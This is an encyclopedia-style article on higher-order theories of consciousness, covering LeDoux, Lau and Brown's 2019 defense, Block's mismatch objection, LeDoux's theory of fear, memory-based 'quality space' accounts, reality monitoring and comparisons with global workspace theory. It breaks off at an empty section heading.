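# Joseph LeDoux and Hakwan Lau on Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness

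## What higher-order theory claims, and the 2019 paper that defended it

Higher-order theory is a family of theories about what makes a mental state conscious. Its defenders hold that a brain state that represents the world, such as activity in visual cortex that represents a color, gives rise to experience only if the brain also represents or monitors that state. The idea came out of philosophy. Two of its main advocates in neuroscience are Joseph LeDoux, who spent decades at New York University studying emotion and the brain's responses to threat, and Hakwan Lau, who studies visual awareness. In 2019 they and the philosopher Richard Brown published a defense of the theory, *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, which set out what the theory requires and answered its critics.

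### The terms and the rival theories

Consciousness in this debate means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, rather than merely being awake and responsive. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself.

When someone looks at a red apple, light from it drives neurons in the visual cortex, and their activity carries information about redness and shape. This activity is a first-order representation, meaning a representation of something in the world or the body. A higher-order representation represents or monitors another of the brain's own states, in this case the seeing of red rather than the apple. In words, the first-order state would be "red apple there" and the higher-order state "I am seeing a red apple," though the theory does not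 require the brain to form sentences. Most higher-order theorists expect to find higher-order representations in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes.

Local theorists think the right activity within sensory cortex is enough for experience. In one version, the signal for red becomes conscious when later visual areas send activity back to the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex.

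According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it to many systems. Speech, memory and planning could then all use the signal for red, but it would remain essentially the same signal.

According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a physical system's integrated cause-effect structure. A quantity called phi measures this integration, roughly as how much the system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts taken separately.

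### How LeDoux and Lau came to the theory

LeDoux recalled in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From an Outsider to a Champion for the Cognitive Neuroscience of Emotion* (2026) that he had two degrees in business and marketing and no scientific training when he entered graduate school at Stony Brook. There he met Michael Gazzaniga, who was testing patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated to control epilepsy. These split-brain patients made up reasons for actions that their speaking hemisphere had not initiated. LeDoux came to suspect that emotional behavior might work in the same way, with the brain producing it unconsciously and the person then telling a story to make sense of it.

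LeDoux turned to studying rats and the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps control responses to threat. Such work encouraged the popular idea that the amygdala is the brain's "fear center," which LeDoux rejects. He thinks the amygdala's responses are ancient defensive reactions, while fear is the conscious feeling. Brown and colleagues cite clinical evidence for this distinction. Electrical stimulation of the amygdala reliably produces bodily responses but only rarely feelings, and patients with amygdala damage can still report fear.

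Lau came to the theory through experiments on vision. In 2006, he and Richard Passingham found conditions in which people's reports of seeing declined but their ability to discriminate the stimuli did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001) lists this among the findings that favor a higher-order account. In 2011, Lau and David Rosenthal, the philosopher who developed the best-known version of the theory, reviewed the empirical case for it and proposed particular prefrontal areas as the site of higher-order representations.

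The two lines of work share a history. LeDoux, Michel and Lau traced it through three groups of patients in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* (2020).

Amnesia patients such as H.M., who had lost tissue in the medial temporal lobe, could learn motor skills like drawing an object while watching it in a mirror, but could not remember learning them. In split-brain patients, an image in the left half of the visual field reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most people cannot produce speech. These patients could not name what they had been shown, but could pick it out with their left hand. Gazzaniga's patient P.S. stood up in response to a written command that reached only his right hemisphere, then explained, using his left hemisphere, that he had needed to stretch.

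Blindsight patients have damage to the primary visual cortex and deny seeing stimuli in the affected part of the visual field, but they guess what is there with accuracy well above chance. Larry Weiskrantz, who coined the term "blindsight", gave them "commentary keys" to press after each guess to indicate whether they had consciously seen the stimulus or answered on some other basis. Later scans of a patient with blindsight in only part of the visual field showed more prefrontal activity for conscious sight than for blindsight.

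LeDoux and colleagues conclude that people can respond sensibly to a stimulus without being able to consciously report it. They add that researchers in all three traditions independently traced consciousness to higher cognitive processes that depend at least partly on prefrontal cortex. That conclusion fits global workspace theory just as well, as they acknowledge, so the history gives a reason to look beyond sensory cortex but does not favor higher-order theory in particular. The split-brain evidence is also complicated by the case of P.S., whose right hemisphere could spell with Scrabble letters and gave "race car driver" as his desired occupation, while his left hemisphere said "draftsman." These answers suggest that the right hemisphere was separately conscious. If it was, the speaking hemisphere's failure to report a stimulus does not show that the brain processed it unconsciously.

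### The two commitments and the transitivity principle

Brown, Lau and LeDoux wrote their 2019 paper because they thought critics had sidelined higher-order theory through misunderstanding. An earlier draft, *The Misunderstood Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, was a list of misconceptions about the theory.

In the published paper, Brown and colleagues name two commitments that make a theory higher-order. The first is that a first-order representation is not sufficient for experience and some higher-order mechanism is also needed. Visual cortex may represent the red apple, and even guide a hand to it, without any experience of red, which local theorists deny. The second is that a creature that is in no way aware of itself as being in a first-order state does not consciously experience what that state represents. Global workspace theorists also require more than sensory activity, but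 they require broadcasting rather than awareness of one's own state, so Brown and colleagues class their theory as first-order.

The commitment to inner awareness follows from what Rosenthal named the transitivity principle. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, treat the principle as common sense: nobody would call a pain conscious if its owner were wholly unaware of being in pain. For the apple, the reasoning runs:

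1. If a person consciously sees red, that person is in some way aware of seeing red. (This is the transitivity principle.)
2. So a person who is in no way aware of seeing red does not consciously see red, whatever the visual cortex is doing. (This is the commitment to inner awareness.)
3. To be aware of something is to represent it.
4. So consciously seeing red requires a representation of the seeing, which is a higher-order representation.

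Step 2 is the contrapositive of step 1, and much of the theory depends on step 3. Weisberg and Rosenthal observe that first-order theorists rarely deny that people are somehow aware of their conscious states. Those theorists instead deny that this awareness explains why the states are conscious.

In higher-order theory, the awareness that makes a mental state conscious has to seem direct, with no inference that the person notices. A person who learns from a trusted friend that he is jealous becomes aware of the jealousy, but the jealousy need not become conscious. The higher-order state that provides this awareness need not be conscious. If it had to be, it would need a third state to represent it, then a fourth, and so on without end. Most higher-order theorists hold that it normally stays unconscious and becomes conscious only when a further state represents it, as happens in introspection.

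Some philosophers reject the starting point. Daniel Stoljar takes "what it is like" to mean how a state makes its subject feel, which doesn't imply self-awareness. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that unconscious anxiety can make people feel a certain way even though there is nothing it is like to be in that state. But Stoljar could reply that such anxiety only changes mood and behavior, and that any feeling it does produce is already an experience.

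### Objections and replies

If consciously seeing an apple requires a thought about one's own seeing, it seems to require a sophisticated mind, with concepts of mental states and a self to ascribe them to. Brown and colleagues attribute much of this objection to vocabulary. Philosophers write out higher-order thoughts as sentences beginning with "I," and readers infer a conscious self that inspects its experiences. Introspection in the ordinary sense is deliberate and effortful, whereas the monitoring that the theory requires is passive and nonconscious. Some defenders think the necessary concepts are innate, some think they are simple, and others doubt that the theory needs concepts at all. Brown and colleagues leave open whether animals and infants meet the requirement.

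A related worry is how many higher-order thoughts the theory requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a view from a high window over a city, with its trees, cars and pedestrians, where every detail might need its own higher-order thought. One reply is that comparative concepts such as "bluer than" would reduce the number. Brown, Lau and LeDoux concede that nobody knows how much processing is needed.

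The simpler these replies make the monitoring, the harder it is to maintain that the person is aware of seeing red, as the transitivity principle requires, and not merely that some mechanism in the brain is tracking a signal.

Critics have also misread the theory as equating consciousness with metacognition, a cognitive process about another cognitive process, because researchers sympathetic to the theory often ask subjects how confident they are in a judgment. Brown and colleagues reply that people rate their confidence consciously, while the higher-order process behind an experience usually runs without their noticing. Confidence tasks are useful because metacognition and consciousness seem to share mechanisms. Prefrontal activity appears to matter for conscious perception, and magnetic stimulation that disturbs it also affects metacognitive judgments. Brown and colleagues also suggest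 that metacognition may have evolved first and that evolution later reused its mechanism for consciousness. Many higher-order theorists still regard a verbal report of awareness, rather than a confidence rating, as the best evidence that a state is conscious.

Some experimenters claim that subjects can make metacognitive judgments about stimuli they do not consciously see. Brown, Lau and LeDoux doubt this because no experiment has shown that subjects discriminate such stimuli only at chance, or that they cannot tell them from a blank. They add that even a sound demonstration would not refute the theory, because not every metacognitive judgment is of the kind that gives rise to experience. This is a fair point, but until someone can identify the right kind independently, evidence about metacognition will support the theory more easily than it can count against it.

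Brown and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that higher-order theory places consciousness in the prefrontal cortex. The theory concerns the cognitive requirements of consciousness, and the prefrontal cortex's role in meeting them is a hypothesis. Prefrontal activity can fall during dreams and psychedelic states, but Brown and colleagues never claimed that more activity means more consciousness, and coarse scans can miss information coded by prefrontal neurons. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex remain conscious, but the region contains many different areas, and some reports of such damage got the anatomy wrong.

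The authors also allow that the higher-order network might recruit different areas in different situations, or extend into the parietal and temporal lobes. Some prefrontal areas might even supply lower-order inputs. All of this is possible, but allowing so many possibilities makes the theory hard to refute with a lesion study. Lau has since written that frontal activity is critical for experience but modest in extent, according to the BJPS Review of Books' *Hakwan Lau, In Consciousness We Trust*.

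### Block and the problem of mismatch

Representations can be wrong. Suppose the apple is green and the visual cortex represents it as green, but the higher-order state represents the person as seeing red. If the person experiences green, the higher-order state seems to have no effect on the experience. If the person experiences red, it is the first-order state that seems to have no effect. Rosenthal accepts this second consequence, because he holds that how things seem depends on how the higher-order state represents them.

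The philosopher Ned Block pushed the problem further in 2011. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, reconstruct his argument around an "empty" case, in which a higher-order state represents the person as seeing red but there is no first-order visual state. If the higher-order state settles how things seem, the person has a full experience of red. But by the transitivity principle, the conscious state is the one the person is aware of being in, and in this case that state does not exist, so it cannot be conscious. Block concluded that the approach was "defunct" and, as Weisberg (2011) quotes him in reply, "incoherent."

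Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg accept the odd-sounding result that a person can be aware of a state of seeing red that does not exist, just as Macbeth is in some sense aware of a dagger that isn't there. In their view, calling such a state conscious only describes how the person's mental life appears to them. Lau and Brown report that some readers find this perfectly sensible and others cannot accept it.

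Brown and colleagues respond differently in the 2019 paper, pointing out that the contents can conflict only in versions of the theory where the higher-order state redescribes what the first-order state represents. For those versions, they treat the possible conflict as a prediction that researchers should find cases in which experience changes with the higher-order state while the first-order state stays the same. This is the stronger part of their answer because it makes the theory testable. However, it does not settle which state is conscious in the empty case, and their own theories differ on that question.

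### Where the authors' versions part

Brown and colleagues compare eight theories on six questions. The table below gives their answers to three of the questions for four versions of higher-order theory. HOROR, short for "higher-order representation of a representation," is Brown's theory, which he and LeDoux used in 2017 to explain emotion. In Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, an automatic process classifies a sensory signal as reflecting the present world, imagination or noise. The multi-state hierarchical model is LeDoux's.

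| Version | Does the brain re-represent first-order content? | Does it need complex thoughts? | Does it need concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought theory (Rosenthal) | Yes, in a different format | Yes | Yes |
| HOROR theory (Brown) | Yes, possibly in a different format | Not clear | Yes |
| Perceptual reality monitoring (Lau) | No | No, higher-order states are mere indexes | No |
| Multi-state hierarchical model (LeDoux) | Yes, from many kinds of lower-order state | No, but they can result | Yes, as schemas |

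None of the four needs explicit metacognition. The sharpest contrast is between HOROR theory and Lau's view.

In HOROR theory, the higher-order state is itself the experience. There is something it is like to have that state, and the first-order state never becomes phenomenally conscious. This resolves Block's puzzle because the conscious state in the empty case is the higher-order state, which does exist. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that, on this view, there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. They also doubt that HOROR counts as a higher-order theory, because no further mechanism explains why the higher-order state is conscious, though they allow that this disagreement may be partly about terminology.

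Lau's higher-order state is an index that points to a first-order state without copying its content, much as a catalog number points to a book. Lau and Brown describe the index's content as something like "I am vividly perceiving" whatever first-order state F represents. The index determines how vivid the experience is, and F determines the particular shade of red. They compare this with acceleration, which depends on both force and mass and can't be calculated from force alone. Because the index doesn't itself represent color, it can't represent red while F represents green. A higher-order thought that one is in pain might explain why the state seems painful to the person in it, but it is hard to see how merely pointing to the state could do so. Weisberg and Rosenthal similarly question whether a pointer alone makes anyone aware of anything. They also note that Lau does not endorse the transitivity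 principle, which is in tension with the 2019 paper because it derives one of its two defining commitments from that principle.

If the first-order state disappears while the higher-order state stays the same, HOROR theory predicts that the person's experience won't change, and they will still have the full experience of seeing a red apple. On Lau's view, the person would have a sense of vividly seeing something, but with no particular color or shape. They would be confident of having seen a color but unable to name it. Lau and Brown suspect that vision at the edge of the visual field is often like this.

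A rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome comes close to a natural test. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations of faces and objects, and can say exactly what they see. A HOROR theorist can accept these reports even if no first-order state remains. On the indexing view, some first-order activity must survive elsewhere in the visual system, because the hallucinations have specific content. In the known cases, the damage spared part of the visual cortex, so they fit both views.

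Brown and colleagues list this as an outstanding question. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex can change experience, but it may also alter activity in sensory areas. They propose recording from first-order regions while stimulating higher-order regions too weakly to disturb the wider network. A stricter test would remove the first-order contribution through a lesion or temporary inactivation. But this would also deprive the higher-order network of its normal input, so a loss of experience would not show which state the experience had depended on. Experimenters would have to stimulate the higher-order regions in a pattern that mimics their natural activity, which Brown and colleagues leave to future methods. Lau and Brown add that it is unknown whether prefrontal activity is fine-grained enough to specify a shade of red. If it is not, the detail of the experience must come from sensory cortex,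 as Lau holds.

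## Memory and emotion in conscious experience, 2020 to 2022

Most of the argument over higher-order theory concerns simple visual experiences such as seeing red. Between 2020 and 2022, LeDoux and Lau tried to extend the theory to richer experiences, which they explained mainly in terms of memory. They built partly on a theory of emotion that LeDoux had published with Brown.

### From a snake to felt fear

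LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, start from LeDoux's distinction between fear and defensive reactions. They attribute the reactions to defensive survival circuits, centered on the amygdala, which detect threats and trigger responses such as freezing and a racing heart. LeDoux and others had helped to blur this distinction by naming the threat-detecting system the "fear system," and in a 2014 article LeDoux called that name a mistake.

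Threats can activate these circuits without the person's awareness. People who are kept from consciously seeing a threatening picture still respond to it in the amygdala and body, but they report no fear, even when told to examine their feelings. Blindsight patients show the same pattern for threats in the blind part of their visual field. Reports of fear also correlate poorly with bodily and behavioral responses, whereas LeDoux and Brown would expect a strong correlation if one circuit produced both.

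Their example of how the feeling does arise is a snake at someone's feet:

1. The visual cortex builds a representation of the snake.
2. Memory systems in the medial temporal lobe supply facts about snakes, including that they can do harm. Working memory, which holds information briefly for use, combines these facts with the visual information. The person is not yet conscious of the result.
3. The brain represents this combined state again. In HOROR theory this second representation is the experience, so the person is now aware of a dangerous situation. The psychologist Endel Tulving called such awareness of facts noetic.
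4. Self-schemas enter the representation. These are bodies of memory about who the person is and how they think, act and feel. The awareness becomes autonoetic, which means that the person experiences the danger as happening to them.
5. In parallel with all this, the amygdala triggers arousal and bodily responses. Their effects feed back to the cortex and alter attention and memory retrieval.
6. The person notices that they are freezing and that their heart is racing. These signs match part of a fear schema, a store of knowledge about fear that people acquire from childhood on. The match activates the rest of the schema, and the person feels afraid.

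The self is necessary but not sufficient for the emotion, because someone can be aware that they themselves are looking at a pencil and feel little about it.

LeDoux and Brown conclude that fear can never be unconscious, because the feeling is the fear, and that people cannot be mistaken about which emotion they feel. They also conclude that if Tulving was right that only humans have autonoetic awareness, other animals may be aware of danger but do not have emotions.

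A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* argues that this last step goes too far, because an implicit sense of self is enough for a primitive emotion. It relies on Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who found similar emotional circuits across mammals. Similar circuits are evidence of similar feelings only if those circuits produce feelings, which LeDoux denies. But his own conclusion about animals depends heavily on a definition of emotion that already includes the self.

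### The dispute over the amygdala and treatment

In their 2019 paper, Brown and colleagues used the same distinction to explain why anxiety treatments have been disappointing. Drug developers had screened compounds by how they affected animal behaviors controlled by subcortical circuits. The resulting drugs changed people's feelings less than researchers had hoped, and the pharmaceutical industry scaled back its work in the area. Brown and colleagues suggested that treatment may have to target the defensive circuits and the higher-order processes separately, because an untreated problem in either could bring back the problem in the other.

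In rare cases, stimulating the amygdala does produce a feeling, and they suggest that activity may have spread from there to higher-order areas. LeDoux and Brown had instead proposed that stimulation causes a vague arousal, which the person then interprets as fear.

The sharpest criticism had come a year earlier, in Fanselow and Pennington's *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework for fear* (2018). It mainly criticizes *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016), in which LeDoux and Daniel Pine proposed separate systems for feelings and defensive responses. Fanselow and Pennington argue instead that a central fear generator, with the amygdala as a major part, produces the bodily, behavioral and felt responses together.

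Fanselow and Pennington's best evidence is a patient, S.M., whose brain damage is confined to the amygdala on both sides. Researchers exposed her to live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films. She never reported more than minimal fear, although she felt other emotions. Patients with amygdala damage can panic when they inhale carbon dioxide, but Fanselow and Pennington attribute this to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that handles very immediate threats. They add that in the studies LeDoux cites of patients who still feel fear, bodily responses survived too, so those studies do not show that separate systems produce the feelings and the responses. They knew of no case in which someone felt fear without any bodily or behavioral response.

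They suppose that unseen threats can cause a bodily response without a feeling because the generator has to be more active to produce a feeling. They also argue that LeDoux's account is logically inconsistent. If the same cortical network produces every conscious experience, then input from the defensive circuit is what makes an experience one of fear, and that brings back the single generator.

In their paper, LeDoux and Brown answer the charge of inconsistency by arguing that circuits for thirst or body temperature can also contribute to fear, as when someone is afraid of dying of dehydration, and that dread about the meaninglessness of life may involve no survival circuit at all. They argue that these states share a fear schema applied to oneself. The reply is coherent, but it needs measurements showing that the body is not aroused during existential dread.

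S.M. remains a difficulty for LeDoux's account. LeDoux and Brown predict that damage to the defensive circuits should "mute but not eliminate" fear, and S.M. showed minimal fear in a haunted house. So large a reduction suggests that the amygdala probably contributes more to ordinary fear than LeDoux's account implies. That would not refute a higher-order theory of emotion. Higher-order theorists already accept that seeing red normally depends on visual cortex, and they could also accept that fear normally depends on the amygdala.

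Fanselow and Pennington make a good case that animal research is useful for developing treatments. Exposure therapy grew out of experiments on dogs and rats. D-cycloserine, a drug meant to improve that therapy, gave mixed results in patients, but its results in animals had also been mixed. It helped rats learn faster that a cue was no longer dangerous, yet their fear could still return. Fanselow and Pennington worry that a science of fear based on verbal report would exclude animals and young children. The 2019 proposal to treat both the defensive circuits and the feeling of fear leaves animal research a role in studying the circuits, but not in measuring the feeling.

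Disappointing drug results are weak evidence for higher-order theory, because drugs fail for many reasons. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness*, a 2023 review, also points out that cognitive theories of emotion generally deny that subcortical circuits are enough for a feeling. LeDoux could therefore be right about the amygdala even if he is wrong about higher-order representation.

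### Three kinds of memory

In LeDoux and Brown's account, memory turns the sight of a snake into fear. In *Seeing consciousness through the lens of memory*, LeDoux and Lau (2020) claim more broadly that everyday human experience cannot be understood apart from memory. They use a three-part model of memory to divide consciousness into components meant to cover everything from the color of an apple to a full feeling of fear. In their summary on LeDoux's page of *My Word* essays, they argue that all conscious experiences involve elements of both memory and meta-representation, the representation of a representation.

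*Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* summarizes LeDoux's 2021 scheme, which links three kinds of memory to three kinds of awareness. Procedural memory, which underlies skills, supports anoetic awareness, which involves no explicit knowledge. Semantic memory, or knowledge of facts, supports noetic awareness, such as recognizing that a snake is dangerous. Episodic memory, or memory of events in one's own life, supports autonoetic awareness, such as recognizing that the snake might harm *me*.

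Memory's role in fear of a snake is easy to understand, but its role in seeing the color of an apple is less obvious, because nobody has to recall an earlier apple to see red.

### Quality space

In 2022, LeDoux and Lau published *The mnemonic basis of subjective experience* with the philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming. They start from the way people describe colors. Someone who tries to explain red will say that it is a bit like orange, less like purple and nothing like black. If a person could say exactly how similar an experience is to every other possible experience, perhaps nothing about its quality would be left to describe.

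A quality space is a map of these similarities. To avoid defining one experience by another, Lau and colleagues base distance on discriminability, meaning how easily a particular person can tell two stimuli apart. One standard way to calculate it comes from signal detection theory. Suppose a woman sees two color patches on each trial and has to pick out the scarlet one. Each patch produces a noisy signal in her visual system, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average signals, in units of the noise. She compares two noisy signals, which makes the noise in their difference √2 times as large, so:

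d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A score of 50%, which is guessing, gives a distance of zero. Some invented scores give the following distances, with a similar test for crimson and blue:

| Pair | Correct answers | Distance (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet and crimson | 60% | 0.36 |
| Scarlet and blue | 99% | 3.29 |
| Crimson and blue | 98.5% | 3.07 |

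The three distances form a thin triangle in which scarlet and crimson are close together and blue is far from both, though slightly nearer to crimson. Adding more colors would fix scarlet's position more precisely, and on this account that position is what scarlet is like for her. Someone with different color vision would have a different map.

Lau and colleagues want the map to include every sense. They suggest that a troubled face may seem more like the sound of thunder than like a gentle stroke on the hand. But nobody would confuse the face with either, so people would score 100% on a two-choice test of either pair, and d′ would be infinite for both. Discriminability works well for neighboring colors, but comparisons across the senses seem to need some other measure.

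### How the brain could use the map

Two features of sensory cortex could allow the brain to hold such a map implicitly. Coding is sparse, so a given stimulus activates only a few neurons, and their location roughly indicates what they represent. Coding is also smooth, so similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons, and scarlet shares many more neurons with crimson than with blue. The mantis shrimp's visual system, by contrast, treats colors as separate categories, so for the shrimp red is no closer to purple than to green.

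Local theorists could accept all of this and conclude that the sensory cortex is enough for conscious experience. Lau and colleagues reply that people know immediately and without effort what an experience is like. They argue that similarities encoded in the wiring of visual cortex do not explain this, so some other mechanism must have learned how those similarities are laid out.

They propose that this knowledge is an implicit, procedural memory, like a skill that someone has but cannot put into words. Prefrontal and parietal areas already send signals back to particular sensory neurons to direct attention, so they must in some sense carry information about what those neurons represent. The same mechanisms may perform perceptual reality monitoring, the classifying process at the center of Lau's theory. One way is to track how reliable the signal is, since a burst of activity means less in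 a sensory area that is always noisy than in one that is usually quiet.

Seeing an apple would involve roughly the following steps. Visual cortex produces a signal for red, and the monitor classifies it as coming from the world. Implicit memory places the signal on the map, which gives the experience its quality. Explicit memory then adds meaning: the object is an apple, apples are food, and this one looks like those from a grandmother's garden. When the situation matters to the person, schemas about the self and information about the body contribute an emotion, much as in LeDoux and Brown's account.

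In a hallucination, the monitor may be faulty, or overactive sensory areas may send it misleading signals. Either way, the person experiences something internal as real. Lucid dreamers know they are dreaming, but the dream still looks real to them. Lau and colleagues infer from this that the monitor works separately from a person's explicit beliefs.

This account partly answers an objection to Lau's earlier view, that a bare index pointing to a sensory state could not make anyone aware of anything. The index now comes with knowledge of how that state relates to all the others. But this may bring back Block's mismatch problem, which Lau's earlier index avoided because it did not represent color. A learned map could be out of date or wrong, and then it might place a signal for green among the reds.

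Much of the proposal is untested, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. They speculate that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, stores the map in a grid code like the one neurons use to track position in physical space. Their main evidence is an experiment in which activity in this region followed a grid-like pattern while people imagined moving through a "space" of mixtures of two odors. The participants had trained on the task, so it isn't known whether the brain uses such a code when someone simply smells coffee. Lau and colleagues suggest testing this by altering this activity when people aren't doing a navigation task and asking them whether their experience changes. They also leave open how the map and the monitor are connected.

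Their ideas about what the map is for are equally tentative. A man who regularly orders a chicken dish at a favorite restaurant, then gets food poisoning from chicken at home, may lose interest in the restaurant although nothing bad happened there. In experiments modeled on such cases, a demanding second task interferes with this adjustment, which suggests that people make it by replaying the earlier experience. But a demanding task probably impairs reasoning in general, so the result is hard to interpret. Lau and colleagues think that replay in sensory detail may help people generalize from one dish to others that taste similar, rather than to a whole category of food.

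### Amnesia

People with severe amnesia seem to be a counterexample to a theory that ties consciousness to memory. H.M. could not form new memories of events, but he was clearly conscious.

H.M. is a counterexample to the claim that experience requires new episodic memories, but the 2022 account does not make that claim. It assigns simple qualities of experience to implicit memory, and amnesia like his largely spares skills and habits, such as his mirror drawing. On this account, he should have seen red as other people do, but experiences that depend on recent events in his life should have been poorer.

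His emotions are harder to explain, because LeDoux and Brown hold that emotion requires a self built from autobiographical memory. They could reply that older memories and general knowledge about oneself are enough. They also cite the psychologist Stanley Klein's distinction between remembering an event, including where and when it happened, and being aware that it happened to oneself. These replies are reasonable, but they leave it unclear how much memory a person would have to lose before the theory predicted that they would have no emotions.

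In *Consciousness as a Memory System*, Budson, Richman and Kensinger link consciousness to episodic memory more directly by arguing that consciousness originally developed as part of that system. This is a claim about evolution, so amnesia does not refute it either. A real test of the 2022 account would need a patient who had lost the implicit map but kept a working visual cortex. If the account is right, such a patient should be able to sort colors correctly but have no immediate sense of what they are like.

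### Telling imagination from perception

Recent experiments bear more directly on reality monitoring. Imagining something reactivates many of the same sensory areas as seeing it, so the brain needs some way to tell the two apart. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) gave each participant a single critical trial, because people quickly learn to expect real stimuli. They found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge the combined signal real when its strength crosses a threshold.

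Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues followed this with a brain-imaging study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). Participants looked for a faint pattern while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. Scientific American reported that when the two matched, participants were more likely to say they had seen the pattern even if it wasn't there. Their judgments varied with the strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, and fluctuations in that activity predicted when they would confuse imagination with perception.

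Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, read this as evidence that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus. The result fits Lau's theory well, but a local theorist could say that strong fusiform activity is itself the experience of seeing the pattern, and that the higher regions only turn it into an answer. Lau and colleagues had cited monkey recordings in which largely separate groups of prefrontal neurons represented perceived and remembered stimuli. Those recordings show that prefrontal cortex carries the information needed for monitoring, but they do not show that experience depends on it.

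The experiments also cover only part of what the theory has to explain. They concern the boundary between imagination and reality, but an imagined pattern is still a conscious experience. Under the theory, the monitor must also separate signals that people experience from noise that they do not.

The brain probably doesn't rely on signal strength alone to tell imagination from reality. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) consider whether it could also use the effort of imagining. Effort is unreliable, because some images come to mind unbidden and people also make an effort when they attend to real objects. Sensory detail varies too much to be enough on its own. They conclude that a flexible process must weigh several cues, and say that it may take place in the prefrontal cortex, though this needs research.

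### LeDoux's two mental models

LeDoux has since revised his side of the theory in *The Four Realms of Existence* (2023), which proposes two mental models, a pre-conscious one that assembles perceptions and memories and a conscious one that follows from it. A 2026 review, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, quotes him as writing that the higher-order state is "not itself consciously experienced" but allows the first-order state to be experienced. This view is closer to Rosenthal's theory than to HOROR theory, which LeDoux had defended with Brown.

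The review questions whether the new scheme needs a separate realm of consciousness. LeDoux's scheme already includes a cognitive realm, in which the brain uses internal models to think and plan. If consciousness only re-represents the contents of perception and memory, it could be part of that realm. LeDoux would have to explain what the conscious model adds. He proposes sustained activity in loops between brain areas as its basis, but this does not obviously explain what the model adds.

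LeDoux has also come to doubt that the self is a useful scientific construct. This doubt is in tension with a theory of emotion whose slogan was "no self, no emotion," but it may not weaken the theory much. LeDoux and Brown had already defined the self as a set of memories about one's life and habits, and a fear schema could draw on those memories whether or not they form a single entity.

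## How the theory differs from global workspace and integrated information theories

Global workspace theory is the closest rival to higher-order theory, since its defenders also expect consciousness to depend on areas beyond sensory cortex, including the prefrontal cortex. Brown and colleagues still classify it as first-order because broadcasting can spread and stabilize the signal "red apple there" without representing that the person is seeing red.

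Broadcasting and monitoring usually occur together, so ordinary perception cannot show which of them matters for consciousness. But a brain could in principle broadcast a signal without monitoring it, or monitor a signal without broadcasting its details, and Brown, Lau and LeDoux think both happen.

### Three cases

Each theory explains blindsight differently. Local theorists can say that experience is missing because sensory areas can no longer send activity back to the primary visual cortex, which the injury has destroyed. In global workspace theory, the signal never reaches the workspace, and some local pathway guides the patient's guess. In higher-order theory, the signal might be good enough for experience, but the brain does not represent it as seeing. Lau's version adds that the damage makes the signal abnormal, so the monitor may fail to classify it as coming from the outside world.

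Brown and colleagues argue against the local account by pointing out that some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex still have visual experiences. They also challenge the workspace account, asking what broadcasting is for if a local pathway can produce such accurate guesses in blindsight. A workspace theorist can reasonably answer that blindsight patients usually have to be prompted to guess and otherwise make little use of the information. Blindsight may not even be unconscious. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites studies in which blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose "weak experience" on a four-point scale instead of answering only "seen" or "not seen."

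Peripheral vision is a better case for higher-order theory. People feel they see color and detail out to the edge of the visual field, although the brain processes color there relatively poorly. Many local theorists accept this impression as accurate and hold that people experience more than they can report. Workspace theorists hold that the details are not conscious until attention brings them into the workspace, so they need some further explanation for the impression of seeing them all at once. Brown and colleagues explain the impression as "subjective inflation," in which the higher-order state represents the person as seeing more than the first-order state contains.

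They cite experiments in which people were more likely to report an absent target when the location was peripheral or unattended. Block replied that these false alarms may show only a bias toward answering "yes," and that treating them as evidence about experience assumes what the experiments should prove. Brown and colleagues respond that a mere strategy should disappear with training and feedback, but the false alarms persisted. This makes a deliberate strategy unlikely, but an automatic decision process could be just as hard to retrain, and it could bias people's answers without changing what they experience. Block also argued that peripheral color vision is quite good if experimenters enlarge the stimuli. Brown and colleagues answer this easily, since objects do not grow when they move into the periphery.

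Brown and colleagues' description of inflation also fits poorly with their theory. They write that people may experience their states as rich when "their conscious experience lacks this richness." But if the higher-order state determines what an experience is like, the experience is rich and only the first-order representation is poor.

The third case is meant to show broadcasting without visual experience. When people have to remember a few abstract shapes for several seconds, some picture them vividly. Others, including people with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery, seem to remember them equally well. The shapes are available for reasoning and report in both groups, so Brown and colleagues ask why only one group has anything like the experience of seeing them. The amount of incoming sensory information can't fully explain the difference, because dreams are vivid without any.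 Brown and colleagues attribute it to higher-order processes.

Local theorists can attribute the same difference to weaker activity in visual cortex. Workspace theorists can point out that people with aphantasia are conscious of the shapes in some way, since they know what they are remembering, and that they may do the task with words or spatial relations instead of images. People with and without aphantasia would then broadcast different information. Brown and colleagues concede that their cases do not prove global workspace theory wrong. The aphantasia argument would be much stronger if someone showed that the two groups hold the same information in the same form.

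### Matching performance while awareness differs

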